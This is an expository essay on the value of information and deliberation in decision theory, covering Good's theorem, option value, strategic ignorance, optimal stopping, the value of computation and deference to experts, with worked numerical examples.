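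Bradley and Steele use the first assumption to explain why someone about to read *Murder on the Orient Express* can refuse to hear who did it. Hearing the answer would spoil the book, so the information isn't free in Good's sense, even though it costs no money.

Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds if the agent is uncertain which decision it will face, provided that it also learns from the decision it turns out to face. For instance, the fact that someone offers a bet may be evidence about who will win it.

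### Which of two tests is better?

Good's theorem compares running a test with not running one. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell compared tests with each other. One test is more informative than another, in his sense, if we could imitate the second by running the first and randomly altering some of its results. For example, we could turn the 80% test into one that is right 70% of the time by reversing one result in six, chosen at random.

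Blackwell proved that a more informative test is at least as valuable as a less informative one to every agent that maximises expected utility, whatever decision it faces. Conversely, if one test is not more informative than another, the other is better for some decision. In *Deference and Infinite Frames*, Weatherson (2026) notes that philosophers have paid much less attention to the converse.

The converse matters because many pairs of tests can't be ranked. Suppose a strict inspector passes half of all sound projects and never passes an unsound one. At a credence of 0.7, following her verdict is worth 0.35 × 100 = 35, which is 10 more than approving now. The 80% test adds 22. But if an unsound project would lose 1,000 instead of 150, the agent would decline it even after a favourable result from the 80% test, so that test would add nothing and the inspector would add 35.

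Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, explains the ordering in terms of flexibility. With no test, the agent can approve all projects, approve none, or choose at random. With the 80% test, it can also approve 80% of the sound projects and only 20% of the unsound ones, but it cannot approve all the sound projects while rejecting all the unsound ones. Ye proves that one test is more informative than another exactly when it allows every pattern of approvals that the other allows.

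### A test can end a deadlock

The Optimist and the Pessimist put different values on the 80% test.

| | Approve now | Decline | Test, then approve only if favourable | Value of the test if this credence decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (0.9) | 75 | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| Pessimist (0.5) | −25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Equal weighting (0.7) | 25 | 0 | 47 | 22 |

If the Optimist were in charge, an unfavourable result would lower its credence only to 0.69, and it would approve anyway. The test would therefore be worth nothing to it. The Pessimist would decline without the test but approve after a favourable result, so it would gain 25 from the test.

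An agent that gives the two credences equal weight values the test at 22, well above 12.5, the average of the advisers' valuations. Information is worth most to an agent that is close to changing its mind. At the break-even credence of 0.6, the same test would be worth 36.

Now suppose that each adviser has a veto and that declining is the status quo. The Optimist would rather approve immediately, but the Pessimist blocks that. Both would rather test, and approve only if the result is favourable, than decline. They value that plan at 69 and 25, and declining at 0, so they can agree on the test as long as it costs no more than 25.

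Unlike Wentworth and Lorell's pizza contract, this agreement needs no enforcement, and neither adviser has to promise to accept the result. After a favourable result, the Optimist's credence is 0.97 and the Pessimist's is 0.8, so both want to approve. After an unfavourable result, the Pessimist's credence is 0.2, so it vetoes.

If the project would go ahead unless the agent cancelled it, the test would not help. The Optimist would refuse to make the project depend on the test, because it would expect a payoff of 69 from following the result and 75 from going ahead regardless. Even if the agent ran the test, the Optimist would veto cancellation after an unfavourable result. Only a test that was right more than about 86% of the time could change its mind.

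### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

An agent can often get more information just by waiting, but the information comes too late if the agent has already made an irreversible choice. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis overlooks this because it compares acting now only with never acting, not with acting later on better information.

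The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the point with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Suppose farming is worth 60 in each of two periods. The uncleared forest is worth 30 in the first period. In the second, it is worth 150 if it contains valuable genetic information and 10 if it does not. The probability that it does is 0.4, and the government will find out by the start of the second period.

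| Policy | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Preserve it for good | 30 | 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 10 = 66 | 96 |
| Preserve it now and decide later | 30 | 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 60 = 96 | 126 |

A conventional analyst would compare 120 with 96 and recommend clearing the forest. Waiting is better than deciding now, because the government can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise.

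Economists use "option value" for two quantities, which Traeger (2013) distinguishes in *What's the Option?* The quasi-option value of Arrow, Fisher and Henry is what the information adds if the government preserves the forest for now. Without the information, the government would keep the forest in the second period too, for a total of 96, so the quasi-option value is 126 − 96 = 30. The option value of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck is the amount that the chance to wait adds to the best now-or-never choice, or 126 − 120 = 6. The OECD, however, calls this second quantity the quasi-option value.

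The government would also use the two numbers differently. Clearing the forest now is worth 24 more than preserving it for good. The quasi-option value of 30 is larger, so the government should wait. If the probability of valuable genetic information were 0.3 instead of 0.4, waiting would be worth 117, which is less than clearing the forest now, so the government should clear it at once. The quasi-option value would still be 27, but Dixit and Pindyck's option value would be zero.

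In the second case, clearing now would beat preserving for good by 38. But even without new information, the government would clear the forest in the second period, and that possibility is worth 8. This counts in favor of waiting, so the right comparison is between 38 and 27 + 8 = 35.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the value of information in the whole decision bounds the quasi-option value, although the two are distinct. He also found that some of his conclusions change if the choice is not all or nothing, for example if a government can clear a tenth of the forest, an option the table leaves out.

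Irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting. In climate policy, an example the OECD discusses, money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, but the damage from warming during a delay may also be irreversible. The value of waiting also varies widely in practice. In a study of forests in Costa Rica, it justified more conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation people needed for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

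### Refusing information to avoid risk

Free information can look harmful to an agent that violates one of Good's assumptions. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility theory, for example, lets an agent give bad outcomes more weight than they get in expected utility theory. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If a cautious agent squares these chances, a coin toss between 0 and 100 is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 to it.

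Ye gives an example in which this agent refuses free information. The agent must choose between two lotteries whose payoffs depend on which of three states is true.

| | State 1 (chance 1/6) | State 2 (chance 1/3) | State 3 (chance 1/2) | Risk-weighted value now | Value if state 3 is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Riskier lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.22 |

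The agent now prefers the safer lottery. Suppose it can find out whether state 3 is true. If it is, both lotteries pay 0. If it isn't, the agent will switch to the riskier lottery. Finding out is therefore equivalent to choosing the riskier lottery, which the agent currently values at 0.14, half as much as the safer one. So it should refuse the information, and even pay a little to avoid it.

In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak accepts that refusing evidence can be rational, arguing that the possible benefits of looking sometimes do not make up for the risk that the evidence will be misleading. In *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow go further, arguing that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the aim is to have accurate beliefs. Other philosophers count such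 results against theories like Buchak's.

Some philosophers have used Buchak's framework to argue that privileged people can rationally avoid learning about their privilege. Yong Xin Hui replies that such arguments are unreliable in practice because they depend on details such as how relevant the person expects the information to be.

Ye answers that the information does no harm if the agent can stick to a plan, such as taking the safer lottery whatever it learns. Ignoring the evidence is always one of the available plans, so more evidence can never make the best plan worse. Ye concludes that an agent certain to follow the plan that looked best beforehand should always prefer more free evidence to less.

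On this account, the agent refuses because it lacks self-control. But to stick to its plan, it would have to choose the safer lottery when it prefers the riskier one. Gustafsson's objection that rational preferences should not depend on past plans is therefore stronger here than it was against an agent that used its plans only to choose between options it couldn't rank.

### News that divides the advisers

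Information can also create a deadlock. In an example from Bradley and Steele, urns X and Y each hold ten marbles. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

The agent is like a committee in which Mrs Black is certain that all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr White is certain that they are all in urn Y. Before they know which urn the coin has selected, both give black a probability of one half. The bet is worth 1 to each, so they accept it.

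Suppose they first learn which urn it is. If it is X, Mrs Black expects to win 3 and Mr White expects to lose 1. If it is Y, the reverse is true. A committee that uses maximin judges each option by the lowest expected utility any member assigns it, so it will now refuse the bet in either case. So will a committee whose members have vetoes, if not betting is the status quo. Both members therefore expect 0 if they learn which urn it is, and they would pay almost 1 to avoid learning it.

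Either member would want the information if they were deciding alone. Mrs Black would bet only if the urn was X, and learning which urn it was would raise her expected gain from 1 to 1.5. The same is true of Mr White. Good's theorem holds for each member, but neither controls what the committee will do with the information.

Bradley and Steele recommend maximality, which allows any option unless another is better on every credence. After learning the urn, a committee that follows this rule may bet or decline to bet. Mrs Black therefore can't tell whether learning will be worth 1.5, 1, 0 or −0.5 to her, and the rule permits the committee to learn or to pay a small sum to avoid learning.

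They prove that maximality never requires an agent to refuse free information. After any result, each member's preferred option is among those the committee may choose. By Good's theorem, no member can then be sure that learning will be worse than not learning. They also argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better. A rule that ranks every option must violate the independence axiom, and such rules can require refusal.

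Allowing people to pay to avoid evidence is still awkward, because Bradley and Steele themselves say that any sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay to avoid it. Mrs Black and Mr White could get the same benefit without paying if they agreed in advance to bet regardless of which urn came up.

### Keeping a later self in the dark

A person who expects to misuse information may have good reason not to seek it. Suppose someone with the present bias described earlier counts everything that isn't immediate at 70% of its value. Next week she will be offered a dessert that gives 10 units of immediate pleasure and later does either 12 or 20 units of harm, with equal probability. This week she can find out which it will be.

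If she doesn't find out, she will expect a harm of 16 next week and count it as 11.2, which is more than 10, so she will decline the dessert. If she learns that the harm is 12, she will count it as 8.4 and eat the dessert. Judged this week, when the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, eating it is a net loss of 2. If the harm is 20, she will decline either way. Finding out therefore leaves her worse off by 1 on average.

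Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person who repeatedly chooses whether to consume something with unknown effects on her future welfare. She can learn about the effects at no cost, but cannot commit herself to what she will consume or learn later. They show that her successive selves may all stop learning at some point, and prove that whenever this happens, every self is better off than if she had learned everything.

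Such ignorance is not always useful. If the lower harm in the example were 3 instead of 12, the dessert would sometimes be worth eating, and the person should find out how harmful it is.

Some people apparently stay ignorant so they can indulge now, whereas the dessert-eater does so to restrain a later self. In an experiment in *Strategic self-ignorance*, 58% of participants ignored free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal, and those at risk then ate significantly more. In the paper's model, present-biased people ignore such information to avoid guilt.

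### Evidence that the agent cannot fully recognise

Good also assumed that the agent can tell exactly what it has learned. Ye discusses a clock with no markings, whose single hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4. From a distance, a person can rule out only the direction opposite the true one. If the hand is at 1, she can rule out only 3, which leaves 1, 2 and 4, so she is two-thirds confident that the number is even.

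She can bet on odd or on even, winning 0.4 if she is right and losing 0.6 if she is wrong. Without looking, she would refuse both bets. If she looks, she will always bet on the wrong one, choosing even at 1 or 3 and odd at 2 or 4. She should therefore refuse to look, although her evidence would be true and free.

She would avoid the loss if she could work out what her evidence was, because only one position of the hand leaves exactly 4, 1 and 2 open. Ye assumes that she can't see precisely enough to do this.

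In 1989 the economist John Geanakoplos found weaker conditions under which free evidence is still never worse than none. One is that whenever two possible pieces of evidence overlap, one contains the other. The clock violates this condition because {4, 1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} overlap, but neither contains the other.

But these weaker conditions do not guarantee that more evidence is better than less. Weatherson proves this with three equally likely worlds and a bet that pays 3 in the first, 9 in the second and −6 in the third. An agent can take the bet or decline it and get 0. The table shows which worlds the agent's evidence leaves open and what the agent then does.

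| | In world 1 | In world 2 | In world 3 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1, 2, 3: bets | 1, 2, 3: bets | 1, 2, 3: bets | 2 |
| Coarse evidence | 1, 2, 3: bets | 2, 3: bets | 3: declines | 4 |
| Finer evidence | 1, 3: declines | 2: bets | 3: declines | 3 |

The finer evidence rules out every world that the coarse evidence rules out, and in worlds 1 and 2 it rules out one more. Yet the agent's expected return is lower with the finer evidence. In world 1, the extra world ruled out is the one where the bet pays most, so the agent sees an even chance of winning 3 or losing 6 and declines a bet it would have won.

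In world 3, the agent would know it was in world 3. In world 1, it doesn't know this, and if it noticed that it didn't, it could infer that it was not in world 3. The agent is like a guard who knows there is a fire when the alarm rings but doesn't conclude from silence that there is none. If agents always noticed what they had failed to learn, Blackwell's result would apply, and the finer evidence would be at least as good as the coarser evidence.

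Ye's remedy works here too. The agent could plan to bet unless its evidence leaves only world 3 open, and this would raise the return from the finer evidence to 4. But in world 1 it would have to bet even though, by its own credences, the bet had an expected value of −1.5.

### Would bargaining advisers pay for moral information?

Many people study ethics hoping to become more confident about what they should do. In his Happier Lives Institute essay on internal bargaining, Plant asked whether representatives of moral theories, bargaining over a person's resources, could ever have a reason to want such study. He imagines a philanthropist with 40% credence in theory A, which favours AI safety, and 60% in theory B, which favours reducing poverty. Each theory's representative is certain of its theory and controls a matching share of the money. She suspects that studying more philosophy would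 shift her credence to 50% in each. A's representative would then gain a tenth of the money from B's, so they would disagree about whether she should study, and neither would care about finding the truth.

However, the example has a flaw. If the philanthropist follows Bayes' rule, her average credence after studying must equal her current credence. If she expects it to be 50% after studying, it should already be 50%.

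Suppose instead that studying has a 40% chance of raising her credence in A to 70% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 20%, for an average of 40%. If the representatives accept these chances, each expects to keep the same share of the money, so neither has any reason to study and both would object to paying for it.

But a representative who is certain that A is true should expect the arguments to favour A more often than the philanthropist does. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a result that favours A is 70% if A is true and 20% if B is true. A's representative therefore expects study to raise A's share from 40% to 55%, and B's representative expects it to raise B's share from 60% to 70%, so both now want her to study.

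Like the duellists' agreement in Gilboa and colleagues' example, this agreement depends on opposite beliefs, but the philanthropist has reason to approve of it. By her own credences, studying raises the expected share of her money that goes to the true theory's cause from 52% to 64%. Bargaining advisers can therefore value moral information if each uses its own theory to predict the results and good arguments tend to favour the truth.

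Plant suggests adding some undecided representatives, who would benefit from forming a view. He also credits Patrick Kaczmarek with the idea that committed representatives would look for factual information that might win the others over. This would give committed representatives a reason to investigate, but also to look mainly for evidence that supports their own side.

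## When should deliberation stop?

A test that was right 80% of the time was worth 22 to the agent with the project. Suppose the test is a judge's opinion and the agent can consult as many judges as it likes. After each opinion it can approve, decline or ask again. If every judge is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each favourable opinion multiplies the odds that the project is sound by 4, and each unfavourable one divides them by 4.

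| Opinions so far | Credence that the project is sound | Best choice without more advice | Value of one more opinion | Value of two more together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | Approve, worth 25 | 22 | 26 |
| One unfavourable | 0.37 | Decline, worth 0 | 10.5 | 19.8 |
| One favourable | 0.90 | Approve, worth 75.8 | 0 | 5.7 |

After an unfavourable opinion, there is a 42% chance that the next will be favourable. That would return the credence to 0.7, where approving is worth 25, so the second opinion is worth 0.42 × 25 = 10.5.

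A second opinion alone is worthless after a favourable first one, because even if it were unfavourable, the credence would fall only to 0.7 and the agent would still approve. But there is a 9.8% chance that the next two opinions will both be unfavourable. The credence would then be 0.37, and the agent would avoid an expected loss of 57.9 by declining. The two opinions together are therefore worth 0.098 × 57.9 = 5.7.

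An agent that looked only one step ahead would stop after the favourable opinion, even if further opinions cost almost nothing. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) point out in *Selecting Computations* that such an agent tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one piece of evidence. They also prove that it never stops too late, so if one more step is worth its cost, the agent should continue. If one more step isn't worth its cost, stopping is certain to be right only if the same would be true at every credence that further evidence could lead to. Here, further evidence could lead back to a credence of 0.7, where another opinion is worth 22.

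All these figures depend on the judges' independence. A second judge who always repeated the first would add nothing. A person's own second guess adds less than an independent judge's would, because both of that person's guesses share a personal bias.

### Stopping at two thresholds

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for sampling one item at a time, which factories could use for quality control. After each item, the inspector compares how probable the results so far would be under two hypotheses. She stops when the ratio of these probabilities rises above one threshold or falls below another. Wald set the thresholds to limit how often she would wrongly accept or reject a hypothesis. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949), Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick started instead from the costs of sampling and of choosing the wrong action. With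 two actions and a fixed cost per observation, the best policy again has two thresholds.

Suppose each opinion on the project costs 5. The agent should keep asking until the favourable opinions outnumber the unfavourable ones by two, or the reverse. Its credence is then 0.97 or 0.13. This takes 2.9 opinions on average and has an expected payoff of 48.5 after fees. If the agent had to fix the number of opinions in advance, its best choice would be three, with an expected payoff of 43. The flexible plan is better because it saves a fee when the first two judges agree and buys more advice when they don't. An agent that looked only one step ahead would do almost as well, with an expected payoff of 47.7.

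At a credence of 0.97, even perfect information would be worth only 3.9, which is less than the fee for one opinion. At 0.13, it would be worth 12.7, but the agent would need at least two favourable opinions to change its mind, and the chance of getting them is too small to justify the fees.

The thresholds don't depend on how many opinions the agent has already bought, so if the judges keep disagreeing, it should keep asking. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the price of a step, which here is 45 ÷ 5 = 9, but the actual number has no limit. About 1% of the time, the agent will buy at least ten opinions and so spend 50 or more, although perfect information was worth only 45 at the start. Continuing can still be worthwhile because the earlier fees are gone whatever the agent does, and at a credence of 0.7 the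 next opinion is worth as much as the first one was.

### Why slow decisions are often less accurate

Psychologists use a continuous version of this process, the drift-diffusion model, to explain quick choices, such as which of two snacks to eat. The evidence at time t is

Z(t) = δt + random noise.

Positive values of the evidence favour the option on the left, and negative values favour the one on the right. The drift, δ, is larger when one option is much better than the other. The person chooses left if the evidence reaches an upper threshold and right if it reaches a lower one. *Sequential Evidence Accumulation* (Strzalecki, 2023) lists introspection and memory as sources of evidence, alongside external ones.

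With constant thresholds, slow and fast decisions are equally accurate. The same is true of the project, where a lead of two favourable opinions gives a credence of 0.97 whether the agent has heard two judges or twenty. In many experiments, however, people are correct less often when they take longer.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, explain this by changing what the person knows at the start. Constant thresholds are best if she knows how much better one option is and only has to find out which. If the evidence is balanced after a long time, she must put this down to noise and carry on. But someone choosing a snack usually doesn't know the size of the difference. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, she can infer that the snacks are about equally good. A mistake would then cost little, so she should just pick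 one. The thresholds therefore shrink towards zero, at a rate close to

b(t) = 1 ÷ (g + ht),

where g and h depend on the cost of time, the noise and how uncertain she was at first.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that slower decisions are less accurate on average over many choices, as long as the person's initial beliefs are correct. More time brings more information, which by itself would make slow decisions more accurate, but two effects together outweigh this gain. In any given choice, the person stops early when the evidence happens to be clear, and clear evidence is usually right. Across different choices, the easy ones tend to produce clear evidence, so the slow decisions are mostly the hard ones. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) extends the result to people who can choose which option to study.

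Someone who cut short her hard decisions would be even less accurate on them, so none of this is an argument for hurrying. If an experimenter randomly sets when people must answer, the model predicts that those given more time will be more accurate.

Fudenberg and colleagues tested the model on an earlier experiment in which 39 hungry people rated 70 foods and then made 100 choices between pairs. The estimated thresholds fell over time for all but three of them. The raw decision times are weaker evidence, because only 12 people were significantly faster when they chose the food they had rated higher, though nobody was significantly slower. People rarely chose the lower-rated food, so there were few such choices to compare. In a later experiment by Bhui, people judged which way most of the dots on a screen were moving and earned more when the majority was larger. Quicker decisions were again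 more accurate. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports that the behaviour of chess players also fits a model of this kind.

These results support falling thresholds, but they don't prove that people stop at the best time. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that almost any pattern of thresholds is optimal if the modeller can freely choose how the penalty for time varies. The case for optimal stopping therefore depends on assuming that each extra second carries the same penalty.

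The advice to pick either option after a long hesitation applies only when balanced evidence means that the options are nearly equal. If the Optimist and the Pessimist argued for a week without agreeing, approving would still be worth 75 to the Optimist and −25 to the Pessimist.

### When thinking has a price

Good's theorem shows that free information can't hurt, but thinking takes time and effort. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) begins with a problem that Savage raised in 1967. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory implies that she should bet according to everything that follows from what she knows, which includes the digit. But working it out might take more effort than the prize is worth.

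In 1968 James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed treating a computation like any other source of information. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a general theory and used it to control a program that played Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

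An agent also has to choose what to think about, and that choice can depend on an option whose value it already knows. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with each value having a probability of one half. Option C has a known value. Learning the value of either A or B subtracts 0.2 from the agent's utility.

| Known value of C | Choose without thinking | Examine A first | Examine B first |
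|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

The figures are expected payoffs after costs, assuming that the agent then examines the other option only if that is worthwhile. If C is worth 0, the agent should examine A first, because A might be worth more than B's average of 1. If C is worth 1, the agent gains more by examining B, because it can fall back on C if B is worth only 0.25. So no fixed ranking of topics by how interesting they are could give the right answer in both cases.

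Economists study a similar problem called rational inattention, an idea Christopher Sims introduced. In the standard models, a person chooses what to attend to and how closely, and information that removes more of her uncertainty takes more attention. She may reasonably ignore a small price change even if the new price is printed in front of her. Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford later connected this approach with models of when to stop gathering evidence.

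### Do people think for the right length of time?

Online chess is a good test of whether people think longer when it is more useful, because players have limited time for the whole game and a strong chess engine can estimate how much further thought would help in a given position. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues analysed more than 12 million games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025). Players spent longer on positions where more computation was more useful, and this pattern was more pronounced among stronger players. The relationship between thinking time and usefulness was closer when the researchers considered only the information available to the player at the time.

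So players spend more time on moves that warrant more thought. This doesn't show that they spend the right amount of time, since a player who took twice as long as she should over every move would show the same pattern.

*Pause before action* suggests that people sometimes act too soon. It assumes that the mental effort of thinking increases with time. Under this assumption, a short wait gave the best balance of benefits and effort in its simulations, and a behavioural experiment showed a similar tendency. The practical advice is to make people wait before they answer, but only briefly.

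It is hard to judge whether someone has given up too soon. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares people with AI models that reason at length before they answer. People sometimes work on a hard problem for a long time and sometimes abandon it early. Someone who fails quickly may have been careless, or may have reasonably judged that more work would achieve little. To tell which, researchers need to know what an extra minute would have achieved and how much the person cared about the answer. For the models, the paper proposes randomly varying their reasoning budgets and measuring how much the extra computation helps.

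### Deciding how to decide

Working out the value of every possible computation can take more computing than making the original decision. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, although a rough estimate of what to compute next can be better than none. The agent must still decide how long to spend on that estimate, and if it needs to deliberate about that too, it faces an infinite regress.

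The regress is also a problem for theorists. If someone chooses actions imperfectly because thinking takes time and effort, it seems inconsistent to assume that she chooses her method of thinking perfectly. Lipman imagines a person choosing between $100 and a gamble that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. She knows the definition of a prime, but not whether this number is one.

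She could choose immediately, or she could test the number on a computer first. She may not know how hard the test would be, so she could buy a book of algorithms, but she may not know which book to buy either. Each time the theorist adds ways for the person to resolve her uncertainty, she has new options to be uncertain about.

Lipman asks whether this process ever runs out of things to add. It may not end after any finite number of steps. Even all the finite steps together can leave something out, because a procedure that draws on every level in turn doesn't belong to any one of them. But Lipman proves that the process eventually stops if the theorist continues beyond these infinitely many steps, as long as there is some limit on how much a single computation can reveal. The final model includes every option, every way of thinking further and all the person's uncertainty about them. The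 theorist then only has to assume that the person chooses what seems best to her.

The theorist goes through the infinite sequence, while the person only has to act on her impressions. The proof therefore removes the inconsistency from the theory but doesn't help anyone decide when to stop thinking. It also doesn't show where the person's impressions come from, and they may be badly wrong. Lipman accepts that the model needs further assumptions about these impressions before it can produce useful results.

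In the 1950s, Herbert Simon suggested a more practical approach, which he called satisficing, where people set a standard and take the first option that meets it. Suppose a student is viewing flats whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each viewing takes 2 points of effort.

| Lowest quality she will accept | Average quality of the flat she takes | Average number of viewings | Average result after effort |
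|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 80 | 90 | 5 | 80 |
| 90 | 95 | 10 | 75 |

The best standard is 80, and at that standard satisficing is the same as optimal stopping. The student would need to know the range of flats on offer to calculate it, but a rough estimate is enough, since a standard of 60 or 90 would leave her only 5 points worse off. Simon also thought that people adjust their standards as they search, raising them when good options are easy to find and lowering them when they are not. After rejecting ten flats in a row, the student can accept a slightly worse flat than she had wanted without first working out what her standard should have been.

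## When should one let an adviser decide?

The agent that paid judges for their opinions was free to ignore them. If it instead hands the project to a judge and accepts the verdict, it gives up that freedom, so the judge's mistakes matter more.

### Advice and binding verdicts

Suppose a judge recommends approving or declining the project and is right with probability q, whether or not the project is sound. If the agent has a credence of 0.7 that it is sound, then

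expected utility of delegating = 0.7 × 100q − 0.3 × 150(1 − q) = 115q − 45.

Approving without consulting anyone is worth 25, so delegating is better only if q is above about 0.61.

| How often the judge is right | Delegate | Ask, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −22 | 47 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 25 |
| 60% | 24 | 25 |
| 80% | 47 | 47 |

A judge who is right 60% of the time, like the equally accurate test, never changes the agent's mind. His advice is therefore harmless but has no value, whereas letting him decide leaves the agent worse off by 1. If the judge's accuracy is above the threshold, the agent would follow every recommendation anyway, so asking for advice and delegating the decision have the same result. The agent can benefit from the advice of a judge who is usually wrong by doing the opposite, but letting that judge decide would be disastrous.

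The more confident an agent is, the more accurate the judge has to be. The Optimist needs the same 86% accuracy from a judge as from a test, while the Pessimist needs only 60%.

If advice is free and the agent will use it well, delegating can't beat asking, because the agent can always ask and then follow the advice. Delegating can be better when the judge can decide faster than he can explain, when the agent has a hundred such projects and no time to hear about each, or when the agent expects to misuse what it hears, like the dessert-eater who was better off not knowing.

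### Adopting an expert's opinion

Experts often report a probability and leave the recommendation to others. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, imagines someone whose weather app reports, to her complete surprise, a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. To apply Bayes' rule, she would need a prior credence in the hurricane. She would also need to know how likely the app was to report exactly 30% if a hurricane was coming, and how likely if it wasn't. She has probably never thought about any of this. Adopting the app's 30% as her own credence is much simpler.

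That would be exactly right if the app were calibrated, meaning that things it calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time. Roussos accepts that real experts fall short of this. But a layperson seldom knows in which direction the experts err, and she can still expect to do better with their credences than with her own.

Philosophers call the general principle Reflection. If π is the person's credence function and ρ is any credence function the expert might have, Reflection requires that, for every proposition A,

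π(A | the expert's credences are ρ) = ρ(A).

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why Reflection, the principle that one should adopt an expert's credences, fails when experts doubt their own expertise. Suppose a patient knows that one of her doctors, Adam or Ben, is the better judge of her illness, but not which, and she wants to defer to whichever it is. Adam is 90% sure that he is the better judge. On the supposition that he is, the patient must be certain that he is, but Reflection requires her to adopt his credences and so be only 90% sure. Reflection therefore makes it impossible to defer to an expert who might be unsure of being the expert, although people do this all the time.

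The usual repair is New Reflection. On the supposition that Adam is the better judge, the patient should adopt the credences he would have if he learned that he was:

π(A | the expert's credences are ρ) = ρ(A | the expert's credences are ρ).

Adam would then be certain too, and the contradiction disappears.

But New Reflection is too permissive, because it allows the patient to defer to someone she knows to be wrong. Suppose each doctor is 80% sure that the other is the better judge, and the patient thinks each is equally likely to be. The better judge is then 80% sure of the wrong answer. Offered an even bet on which doctor was better, he would bet on his colleague and lose. The patient knows this, and would do better by tossing a coin than by betting as he would. Yet she satisfies New Reflection, because if she supposes that Adam is the better judge, she is certain of it, and he would be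 certain too if he learned it.

The case is artificial, and Dorst and colleagues accept that some kinds of expert could never be like this. Still, an account of deference should exclude the case.

### Deference as power of attorney

Their proposal starts from decisions. To defer to an expert is to prefer, whatever the decision, that the expert's credences settle it and not one's own. It is like giving someone power of attorney, on the understanding that the expert will pursue one's own goals. They call this condition Value. In symbols, if S(w) is the option the expert would choose in situation w, then for every set of options and every option O in it,

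Σ π(w) × (payoff of S(w) in w) ≥ Σ π(w) × (payoff of O in w).

The two overly polite doctors fail this test because of the even bet. Now suppose Adam is 90% sure that Adam is the better judge, and Ben is 80% sure that Ben is. The better judge is then always closer to the truth than the patient, who gives each doctor a 50% chance of being the better judge. She should let the better judge decide any bet on which doctor that is, even though his doubts rule out Reflection.

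Handing over every decision makes sense only if her credence that Adam is the better judge lies between the two doctors' own credences, which are 0.9 for Adam and 0.2 for Ben. If she is already 95% sure that Adam is better, she should not do it. For example, a bet that gains 8 if he is better and loses 92 if he isn't would be worth 3 to her, but neither doctor would take it.

Dorst and colleagues prove a general version of this. The person's credences must be an average of those the expert might have. Each possible expert's credences must be an average of those he would have if he learned that he was the expert and those the other possible experts actually have. In the bad case, Adam's credence that he is the expert was 0.2, but it would have to lie between Ben's credence that Adam is the expert, which was 0.8, and 1.

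They also find a principle about opinions that is equivalent to Value, which they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is the person's own expected value. If she learns only that the expert's estimate is at least t, hers should be at least t too. It follows that if she learns only that the expert's estimate is at most t, hers should be at most t.

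The project example shows why Total Trust matches willingness to delegate. Let X be the payoff from approving the project. An expert who shares the agent's goals approves when his estimate of X is above 0 and declines when it is below. If Total Trust holds, the agent's estimate after hearing his decision is on the same side of 0 as his, so the agent never wants to overrule him. The judge who is right 60% of the time fails this test, because when he recommends declining, the agent still expects a payoff of about 2 from approving.

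Dorst had earlier conjectured that trusting the expert about the probabilities of propositions, including conditional probabilities, would be enough. A counterexample showed that it isn't. In it, a bet pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three possibilities is true.

| Whose credences | Possibility 1 (pays 29) | Possibility 2 (pays −3) | Possibility 3 (pays −13) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
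| The agent | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| The expert, if 1 is true | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
| The expert, if 2 is true | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| The expert, if 3 is true | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

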